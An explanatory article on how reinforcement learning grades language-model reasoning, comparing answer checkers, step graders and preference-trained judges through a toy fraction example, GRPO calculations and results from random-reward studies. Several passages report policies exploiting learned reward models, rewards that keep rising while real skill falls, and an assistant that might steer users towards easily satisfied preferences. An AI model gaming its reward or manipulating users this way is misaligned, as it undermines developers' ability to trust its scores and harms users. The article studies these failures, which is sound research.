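# Reward signals for reasoning: answer checkers, step graders and preference-trained judges

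## Three ways to grade a chain of reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. AI developers use it to improve how large language models work through problems in mathematics, programming and science. A model trained this way writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

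The policy learns from an attempt only through its score, so grading errors can teach it the wrong thing. Developers use three kinds of automatic grader. An outcome verifier checks only the final result, by matching the answer against a key, running a program against tests, or checking a formal proof. Training on these results is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. Preference-trained judges score a whole response roughly as a person would. Some are preference models, which learn from comparisons between responses and output a single number. Others are LLM judges, language models that grade a response, often after writing an assessment.

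### From grades to training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes a training run in which the policy wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each step used 32 questions, or 512 solutions, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million solutions. People could not have graded that many. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one; for programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. Solutions that kept to the required format earned a further reward of equal weight. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

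A raw reward does not yet settle how strongly to encourage a solution. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, and which compares each solution with the others written for the same question. If the policy writes $G$ solutions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

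A toy question makes this concrete. The policy has to simplify 16/64, and it writes four solutions:

- A divides top and bottom by 16 and writes 1/4.
- B "cancels the sixes", striking out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, and writes 1/4.
- C divides correctly and then gives the answer as 0.25.
- D also divides by 16, but works out 64 ÷ 16 as 5 and writes 1/5.

The grader is a program that compares the final answer, character by character, with the string "1/4". It gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, every reward lies 0.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. The advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (This divides by $G$ inside the standard deviation, as *MedLoc-R1* (2026) writes it out. Dividing by $G-1$ would give ±0.87, with the same signs.)

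So training encourages B as much as A, even though B's method is nonsense, and discourages C as much as D, even though C is right. When only the outcome is rewarded, GRPO also gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in a solution the same advantage. B therefore becomes more likely to cancel the sixes as well as to write the 1/4 that follows, and C's correct division becomes less likely along with its decimal point.

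People miss B's mistake too. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer who simplified 16/64 this way in front of engineering students. For more than a minute and a half, nobody objected. The trick rarely works, though. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator for which it does: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Applied to 12/24, it gives 1/4 instead of 1/2.

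A single update that rewards B has little effect, because GRPO limits how much an update can raise the training objective by changing a solution's probability. DeepSeek's version also adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. If the training set holds many fractions, digit-cancelling will usually produce a wrong answer, the checker will give it 0, and the same calculation that encouraged it here will discourage it. Shortcuts are more worrying when they keep producing right answers on the questions the developers happened to collect.

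Because the advantage is relative, the same reward can produce very different advantages. One correct solution among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, but when 15 of the 16 are correct, each of the 15 gets about 0.26. When all 16 receive the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this limitation as one reason to score individual steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, describes two variants developed in response. DAPO filters out groups in which every solution has the same reward, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops it too. Without the division, our four solutions would get +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training would still make B more likely and C less likely, because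 the problem is in the rewards and rescaling them can't fix it.

### Sorting the graders

Most graders differ in which part of a solution they score or where their standard comes from, and their names don't reliably show either.

| Grader | Part of the solution it scores | Source of its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Final result | Answer key, tests or the rules of a proof system |
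| Process reward model | Each step | Labels on steps |
| Preference model | Whole response | Comparisons between responses |
| LLM judge holding the answer key | Usually the final answer only | Answer key |
| Step scorer with labels derived from final answers | Each step | Answer key |
| Preference model trained on right-versus-wrong pairs | Whole response | Answer key, by way of comparisons |
| Rubric | Whatever each criterion names | Mixed |

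LLM judges that are given the correct answer are the most common source of confusion. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to mark answers on several question sets. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and replied YES or NO. The paper withheld the policy's reasoning from the judge to avoid biasing the verdict. Although this judge is a language model, it works as an outcome verifier, and it would pass B just as the string-matcher did. Unlike the string-matcher, it tolerates differences in wording, so it would probably have passed C as well.

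Some systems use a language model as a judge only when fixed rules are inconclusive. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a search agent, first checks for exact match, numerical agreement or equality of sets. It turns to the language model if these checks can't settle the matter, for instance because the policy has used another valid name for the same person. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes judges fine-tuned to recognise equivalent answers from general models that are only prompted to do so.

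Graders that don't look like answer checkers can also depend on answer keys. Step labels written by people are expensive, so many developers derive them from final answers instead, by estimating how often a solution that reaches a given step ends correctly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classifies scorers trained on these estimates as "value-based" and scorers that learned which steps are valid as "correctness-based". The distinction will matter for solution B.

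A preference model can also be trained on pairs in which one response has the right answer and the other a wrong one. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still counts the result as a preference model because the training method is the same, and attributes much of the confusion about the term "outcome reward model" to this practice. Lambert reserves that term for a model that predicts, at every token, whether the final answer will be correct. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses it for models that score whole solutions and were trained on preferences. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check what data each grader was trained on.

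A preference-trained grader does not always score the whole response, so it may have no more access to the reasoning than an answer checker has. For everyday, non-reasoning requests, DeepSeek trained a preference model of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses randomised. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary that the user reads, not the chain of thought, though a separate safety model did score the reasoning.

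Some graders combine features of these three types. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each response against a list of criteria, some checked by a program and others by a judge, and adds the results into one reward. If a program can verify every criterion, the method reduces to RLVR. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a language model to grade entire mathematical proofs, which may have no final answer to check. This grader reads the whole response, as a preference model does, but it is meant to assess validity, so it is closer to an ideal step grader than to a preference-trained judge.

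### Which verdicts count as mistakes

A false positive is a wrong result that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct result that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi turn these into rates. Write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intended and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the grader actually gave. Then

$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde{r} = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde{r} = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

are the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Both are defined against what the designer wanted, so nobody can compute them before deciding what that was.

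Whether the checker is wrong to reject C depends on whether the designer of our toy question cares about the value alone or also the notation. The numbers 0.25 and 1/4 are equal, and Gupta and Joshi use a nearly identical pair, "1/2" and "0.5", to show how string-matching goes wrong. If only the value matters, C is a false negative. But the question asked for a fraction in simplest form, and a schoolteacher setting an exercise on fractions might refuse a decimal. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the more general example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. Whether these count as the same answer can depend on the question and on how strictly the examiner marks.

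B is harder. It is a flawed positive, a solution with the right final answer and invalid reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, define the term formally. A solution with steps $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and final answer $\hat{a}$ is a flawed positive if

$$\hat{a} = a^* \quad \text{and some step } x_t \text{ is logically invalid,}$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer. (They abbreviate it "FP", which Gupta and Joshi use for false positives, and a reader who moves between the two papers can easily go astray.)

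Whether the checker erred in giving B a 1 depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the designer wants right answers, the checker was correct, because 1/4 is the right answer and the intended reward was 1. If the designer wants valid reasoning, the intended reward was 0 and B is an ordinary false positive. Gupta and Joshi also observe that taking $r^*$ to mean final-answer correctness is already a choice.

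The choice depends on how the solutions will be used. Someone who needs 16/64 simplified once has no reason to mind B's method. Someone training a policy that will later be given 12/24 does, even if they care only about right answers, because the method will fail there. The two designers then have an empirical disagreement about whether other training questions will weed out bad methods, so that checking answers is enough, or whether some bad methods will survive the whole set and cause errors later. Where the reasoning is itself the product, as in a proof, a flawed positive is an error from the start.

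### The same four solutions under other graders

An ideal step grader would pass A and C, because all their steps are valid, and fail B at the step that cancels the sixes. In D it would approve 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and mark down 64 ÷ 16 = 5, which shows the developer where the solution went wrong. If a solution earns 1 only when all its steps pass, the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, which reverses both of the string-matcher's questionable verdicts. The advantages are then +1, −1, +1, −1.

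Training can also use the step scores one by one. *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. Suppose A and C have two valid steps each, B has a single invalid one, and D has a valid step followed by an invalid one. Normalising changes the scores of the five valid steps from 1 to about +0.63 and those of the two invalid steps from 0 to about −1.58.

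| Solution | Advantage in first step | Advantage in second step |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.26 | +0.63 |
| B | −1.58 | – |
| C | +1.26 | +0.63 |
| D | −0.95 | −1.58 |

D's first step is correct but gets a negative advantage because the sum includes the mistake after it. Even if every step is scored correctly, the rule for combining the scores can still give a step the wrong advantage.

Real step graders are not ideal, and B shows a weakness in one family of them. Once B reaches 16/64 = 1/4, a correct final answer is all but certain. A value-based scorer estimates the chance of ending correctly, so it should give the cancelling step a high score, while a correctness-based scorer should give it a low one. Pan and colleagues cite work suggesting that the two quantities could be orthogonal, meaning that knowing one tells you little about the other. Graders meant to catch solutions like B need explicit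 instructions about what to look for. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) prompts its LLM checker to look for errors in the reasoning even when the final answer is correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends that developers test step graders on finding faulty steps, since skill at telling right final answers from wrong ones is a different property.

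The facts about the four solutions don't determine how a preference model would rank them. A would probably come first, but the rest of the order depends on who made the training comparisons and what they valued. Annotators who glanced at the last line would prefer B's tidy fraction to C's decimal, while those who followed the working would prefer C. If D laid out its steps clearly, it might even beat B's single unexplained line. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for LLM judges that lists accuracy as one of six considerations, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. Two equally correct versions of solution A, one terse and one with a friendly explanation, could therefore get different scores.

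GRPO then magnifies such differences. Suppose a preference model scores four correct solutions 0.72, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69. An outcome verifier would have given all four a 1, and the policy would have learned nothing from them. After GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, the preference scores become advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The top and bottom solutions get a stronger push than right and wrong answers got from the string-matcher, even though their scores differ by only 0.03, which may reflect a clearer explanation or merely a longer one.

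## The case for rewarding only results that can be checked

The string-matcher in the toy question rewarded a nonsensical method and penalised a correct one, yet many developers prefer graders of this kind for training on reasoning. They accept that a checker ignores the working, but argue that a grader used millions of times must be cheap to run, apply the same standard throughout training, and withstand a policy that gains reward from every grading error it finds.

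Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no computation. Someone has to supply the key, but only once per question, because the same key can check every attempt. Gupta and Joshi add that developers have widely assumed such rewards are hard to game, though their survey questions that assumption. They report that most open reasoning models now rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

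### Why developers distrust learned scores

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave RLVR its name. They were building an openly documented family of language models at the Allen Institute for AI, and they took the usual procedure for training on human preferences and replaced the preference model with a function:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if response } y \text{ to question } x \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

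The team set $\alpha$ to 10 and, as in DeepSeek's training, used a penalty to discourage drift from the starting model. They also tried adding a preference model's scores to the verifiable reward on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics questions. The verifiable reward did better alone, and the added scores made average performance across other tests noisier.

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-R1*, later published in *Nature*, by refusing to use any neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether it scored outcomes or steps. The report gives two reasons: policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, and retraining the models takes computing power and complicates the process. The first problem adds to the second, because developers must retrain the reward model on the new behaviour each time the policy finds another flaw to exploit.

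DeepSeek reports that when it trained a policy against its helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. In the last stage of training R1, DeepSeek therefore confined preference rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps. This is weaker evidence against learned graders of reasoning than it looks, because DeepSeek had built the helpfulness model entirely from non-reasoning questions, so there was little reason to expect it to preserve programming skill. A reward model trained on mathematics might have stayed reliable for longer.

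Rewarding only results can also leave a model freer to discover its own ways of reasoning. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped that stage for a version called R1-Zero, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tried. Checking only the result fits this aim because a grader that scores the working needs a standard for good working, which usually comes from people.

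In its report, DeepSeek also rates language models as robust graders when they compare a short, well-defined answer with a known one, so its position doesn't limit it to simple programs. The position seems to depend more on having a known answer than on the kind of software that checks against it.

### From a response to a reward

According to Gupta and Joshi, an answer checker extracts the answer, normalises it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer.

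Extracting the answer from a response takes some care. DeepSeek required the policy to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program could find it. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response. Under that rule, "she pays 18 dollars for all 3 tickets" would yield 3 instead of 18. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

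Normalising answers removes formatting differences that shouldn't affect the grade. The checker might strip spaces, currency signs and typesetting commands, so that one quarter written in LaTeX and a plain "1/4" become the same string.

The strictest comparison requires identical strings. A numerical comparison accepts values within some tolerance, and a symbolic one subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. DeepSeek used SymPy, a computer algebra library, to compare expressions when it selected R1-Zero's solutions as training material for R1. The numerical and symbolic comparisons would both accept solution C, but none of the three can catch B, because extraction has already discarded the working.

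For programming problems, the grader extracts the code from the response, runs it on a series of inputs and compares each output with the expected one. DeepSeek's hidden tests also covered speed, so a correct but very slow program could fail. For bug fixes taken from GitHub, the model had to repair the code until it passed a set of tests, at least some of which the faulty version had failed.

Codeforces and AtCoder, another competition site, don't publish all their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated test inputs, including large and deliberately awkward ones. DeepSeek then ran solutions already known to be correct and threw out any tests they failed. From the remaining tests, it kept those that caught solutions known to be wrong.

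The second filter matters because a test suite checks a program only on the inputs it contains. Suppose the policy writes a program that simplifies fractions by cancelling shared digits, as B did. It correctly returns 1/4, 1/5 and 2/5 for 16/64, 19/95 and 26/65. The program would pass a suite made up of those three cases, but would almost certainly fail one made of random fractions. Even a good suite can miss faults on inputs it leaves out, and it doesn't check whether anyone could read or maintain the code. Gupta and Joshi find that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites err mostly by accepting faulty programs.

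Lambert and colleagues extended checking beyond mathematics. About half of their 30,000 training prompts included constraints that a program could verify, such as a word count. These checks leave nearly everything else about a response unexamined, so a worthless essay can pass if it has the required length.

### What training on results achieved

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised that to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of the MATH benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

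R1-Zero's solutions also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Neither change was directly rewarded, so DeepSeek takes them as a sign that reflection had proved useful in solving problems. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the rise in accuracy is consistent with DeepSeek's interpretation.

*Tülu 3* reports smaller effects, on models that had already had preference training. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, preference training had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 97.2 to 95.9 after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves the skills it targets but doesn't guarantee a better average.

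These comparisons measure a model before and after training. They can't show how much of the improvement depended on the verifier being right.

### Random rewards on the same benchmark

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *Spurious Rewards* by replacing the verifier with worse and worse substitutes. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model that many RLVR researchers used. They trained it with GRPO, changed only the reward, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from MATH. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

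| Reward | A solution earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer matched the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matched a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | it won a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | it contained a box with something in it | 13.8 |

Rewards based on a coin flip carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced nearly three quarters of the gain. This result did not hold for Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo2, where spurious rewards mostly left accuracy flat or lowered it. The two OLMo2 models gained substantially only from true rewards.

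The result is puzzling because random rewards give training no direction on average. If coin flips had graded solutions A to D, each would have had the same chance of a positive advantage as of a negative one, and the average push on each would have been zero. This holds even when most of the solutions are right, because coin flips penalise right solutions as often as they reward them. Something other than the rewards must supply the direction, and researchers have proposed three candidates.

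#### Clipping that amplifies habits

Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on each update. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, GRPO stops pushing it higher, and it treats decreases the same way. A token with a probability of 0.1 meets these limits at 0.12 and 0.08. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the rule limits only decreases. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often, but the likely one tends to drift upwards, so the model does more of what it already tends to do.

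Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. The 65% of its answers that contained code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to as much as 95.6%. The researchers got part of the effect without training. When they made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

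If this account is right, much of the gain on Qwen came from selecting a method the model already had, and a verifier was only one way to select it. The evidence for clipping's role is weaker than the evidence that the model already had the method. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement without clipping, but those runs were so unstable that some improved and others got worse by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate.

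Clipping also seems unlikely to explain R1. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping limit at 10 instead of 0.2, so a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping applied.

#### Leaked test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to contamination, meaning that test questions were in the model's original training data. As Chen and colleagues summarise its argument, Qwen's mathematics models had seen much of MATH-500, and random rewards reinforced solutions they had memorised. This would be a more serious problem for RLVR research than the clipping account, because if the model is recalling answers, a higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning even when the rewards are accurate.

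*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the switch to memorised answers to particular layers of the network. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This rule assumes part of what it is meant to establish, because a model could also start getting an unseen question right by switching to writing Python.

Questions written after the model's training data ends provide a cleaner test. On AIME 2024, true rewards added 15.3 points and random ones 10.2. On AIME 2025, which postdates the data, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for true rewards, while the substitutes changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are noisy because there are only 30 questions a year, but contamination would produce this pattern. Contamination probably isn't the full explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when researchers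 changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done with memorised answers alone, although it stopped writing code when they told the same problem as a different story.

#### Strong models that noise can't derail

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in the Llama family and in QwQ, another Alibaba line, and argue that contamination can't explain all of these gains. In their model of reward misalignment, random rewards do damage when they favour wrong solutions over right ones, and a strong policy produces fewer wrong solutions that they could favour.

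If 16 solutions get coin-flip rewards and the group's mean is subtracted from each reward, the results for the correct solutions add up to zero on average. The standard deviation of that total is 1 when 8 of the 16 are correct, but only about 0.5 when 15 are. Noise is therefore less likely to push a strong policy far in the wrong direction. This explains why such a policy survives random rewards, but it explains less well why the policy improves, because the average push is still zero. Chen and colleagues also rely mainly on MATH-500, so results from more model families don't fully resolve the concern about leaked questions.

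On this account, a verifier matters most where the policy is often wrong. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, which is compatible with this view. They suggested that larger models retain more knowledge for training to bring out.

#### How much the verifier taught

The starting score is in doubt because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to its prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text can raise its score. Part of the 21.4-point gain may therefore reflect an ability that a better prompt would have revealed without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model's score with ordinary prompting.

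Even so, true rewards worked on OLMo2, while the substitutes did not. On Qwen, true rewards at first made code more common, as the other rewards did, but code then became less common as the model got better at reasoning in words. True rewards still produced gains when the researchers withheld rewards from any solution containing Python, but the format reward no longer did. So Qwen did learn something from the verifier, though the 29.1-point gain greatly overstates how much. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues caution that large gains on Qwen from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability.

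The evidence for R1 is better but incomplete. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with its tests, but acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases. R1 solved 75% of AIME 2025, an exam set after its training, so leaked answers can't explain its ability. Measuring how much the verifier contributed would require training the same base model with random rewards.

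DeepSeek says in its report that pre-trained models already hold substantial potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power bring it out. This is a more modest claim than that the verifier taught the model to reason. Qwen's latent habit of writing Python fits it quite well. But the random-reward experiments do count against treating a higher benchmark score as proof that the verifier was reliable.

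### The limits its supporters accept

A checker can reinforce only what the policy already manages now and then. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including a correct answer. At a 0.1% success rate, the chance is under 2%, so nearly all groups score only zeros and the model learns nothing from them. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. DeepSeek also observed that these models fell into repetition as their responses grew longer. Size wasn't decisive, since a later run succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9%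 for the ordinary version of that model.

Smaller models can often learn to reason with less compute by imitating a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding results for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when it was trained to imitate R1's solutions.

The feedback that does arrive also contains little information. R1-Zero's solutions could run to 65,536 tokens, and every token in a solution shared a single accuracy reward of 0 or 1, even if it was part of a false start that the policy later abandoned. Supporters can reply that scoring unfinished work has its own problems. DeepSeek points out that a long solution may revise or contradict its early parts, which makes it hard to predict from a fragment whether the whole will succeed. A false start followed by a correction may also be worth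 encouraging if the alternative is a policy that never reconsiders.

Finally, rewards based on checkable results suit only some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it couldn't easily determine whether they were correct, although a formal proof checker can grade proofs written in its own language. Tests can check software engineering results, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little large-scale training on such tasks, and R1 improved only modestly at them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* adds creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions by agents to the tasks that are hard to check, because several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality depends on context or on consequences that appear much later. Where DeepSeek lacked a reliable signal, it used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement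 learning to a few hundred steps.

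## The case for grading every step

When a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome verifier gives it a 0, which doesn't show where the error occurred. A process reward model (PRM) that passes the first six steps and fails the seventh provides far more information for training. This matters most on hard problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most attempts at these problems contain an error somewhere, so learning that another attempt failed provides little information.

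Supporters also want to reward valid reasoning directly. An answer checker rewards solution B, which simplified 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, whereas a good step grader would fail it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to assistants. An assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people score each action separately, a later change in what users want can't raise the score of the action that caused it. But the evaluators then have to understand the task well enough to judge each action.

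### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two ways. One version learned to imitate solutions written by people. The other started from five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each question, and trained on those that reached the right answer, over five rounds. When both answered test questions by majority vote, their error rates were similar, at 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for training on results.

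The models differed more in their reasoning. Human annotators read solutions with correct final answers and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of those from the model trained by imitation, against 19.8% from the model trained on results. One solution from the model trained on results calculated the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The annotators often disagreed, however. Counting only errors that both annotators marked gives 4.8% and 7.9%, while counting errors that either marked gives 18.0% and 31.7%. The model trained by imitation has the lower error rate on both counts, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

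Imitating good steps also differs from having one's own steps graded. When Uesato and colleagues trained a step grader on 9,856 step labels, most of the advantage disappeared. They used it to choose among the imitating model's solutions, and 3.5% of the chosen solutions with right answers still had faulty reasoning. A reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well, at 4.4%. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

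Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder questions and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and usually stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly gave them solutions with wrong answers but high scores from the current step grader, because such a solution must contain an error that the grader has missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

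The team then used best-of-N selection to test graders built on GPT-4. This method samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one the grader scores highest. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step grader picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. A grader trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the step grader reached 72.9%, the grader trained on final answers 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

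These two graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on smaller models. They trained every small grader on the same solutions and used the large step grader in place of human labellers. Labels based on final answers worked worst. Labels that marked a solution correct only if the large grader accepted every step worked better, presumably because solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning no longer counted as correct. Labels on individual steps worked best. The last two kinds of label come from the same judgements, so the gap between them is good evidence that knowing where an error lies helps in itself.

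Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and DeepMind's mainly to the number of step labels. That is plausible, since they had about eighty times as many. But they never trained a policy with their graders, so their results show only that step labels help select solutions. Guiding training is harder, because a policy in training, unlike a fixed generator, can adapt to its grader's mistakes.

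### Labels from people and labels from luck

Labelling steps is hard even for experts. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions written by twelve open models. They assigned up to five annotators to each solution and discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions kept from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

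Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. To label a step, they gave a language model the solution up to that point and had it write $N$ continuations. If $a_j$ is the answer reached by continuation $j$ and $a^*$ is the correct one, the step's soft label is

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

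If 6 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. A hard label is cruder, giving the step a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 if none does, so this step would get a 1. Neither method needs a person to read the solution, but at eight continuations per step, a six-step solution requires generating 48 of them.

The resulting grader worked in training as well as in selection. The team used it to reward each step written by Mistral-7B, a small open model, and accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with an outcome-trained reward model instead raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore added about two points over another learned model, but the comparison did not include an exact answer check.

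The label measures the chance of success from a step onwards, so an incorrect step can score well and a valid one badly. In solution D, the policy wrote 64 ÷ 16 = 5. If the model writing the continuations rechecks the division and corrects it six times out of eight, that step scores 0.75. Solution B's cancelled sixes would score higher still. A valid opening to a very hard problem can score 0 because the model is too weak to finish.

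Taking more samples doesn't fix this, and with hard labels it can make it worse. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the chance that the mistake gets a hard label of 1 after $N$ continuations is $1-0.9^N$, which is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports a similar effect in a comparison with hand labels on 160 steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones, but the steps came from GSM8K, where the problems are easy and a valid step usually goes with a right answer.

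### Testing graders on the errors themselves

ProcessBench consists of 3,400 solutions, and a grader has to name the first wrong step in each or declare the whole solution correct. Its score, called F1, combines accuracy on faulty solutions, $e$, with accuracy on sound ones, $c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ec}{e+c}.$$

A grader that passes everything gets $e=0$ and so scores 0.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this test to compare sources of labels. They belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, as do the makers of ProcessBench. They trained a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and also measured how well each copy selected the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of questions.

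| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| LLM judge, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

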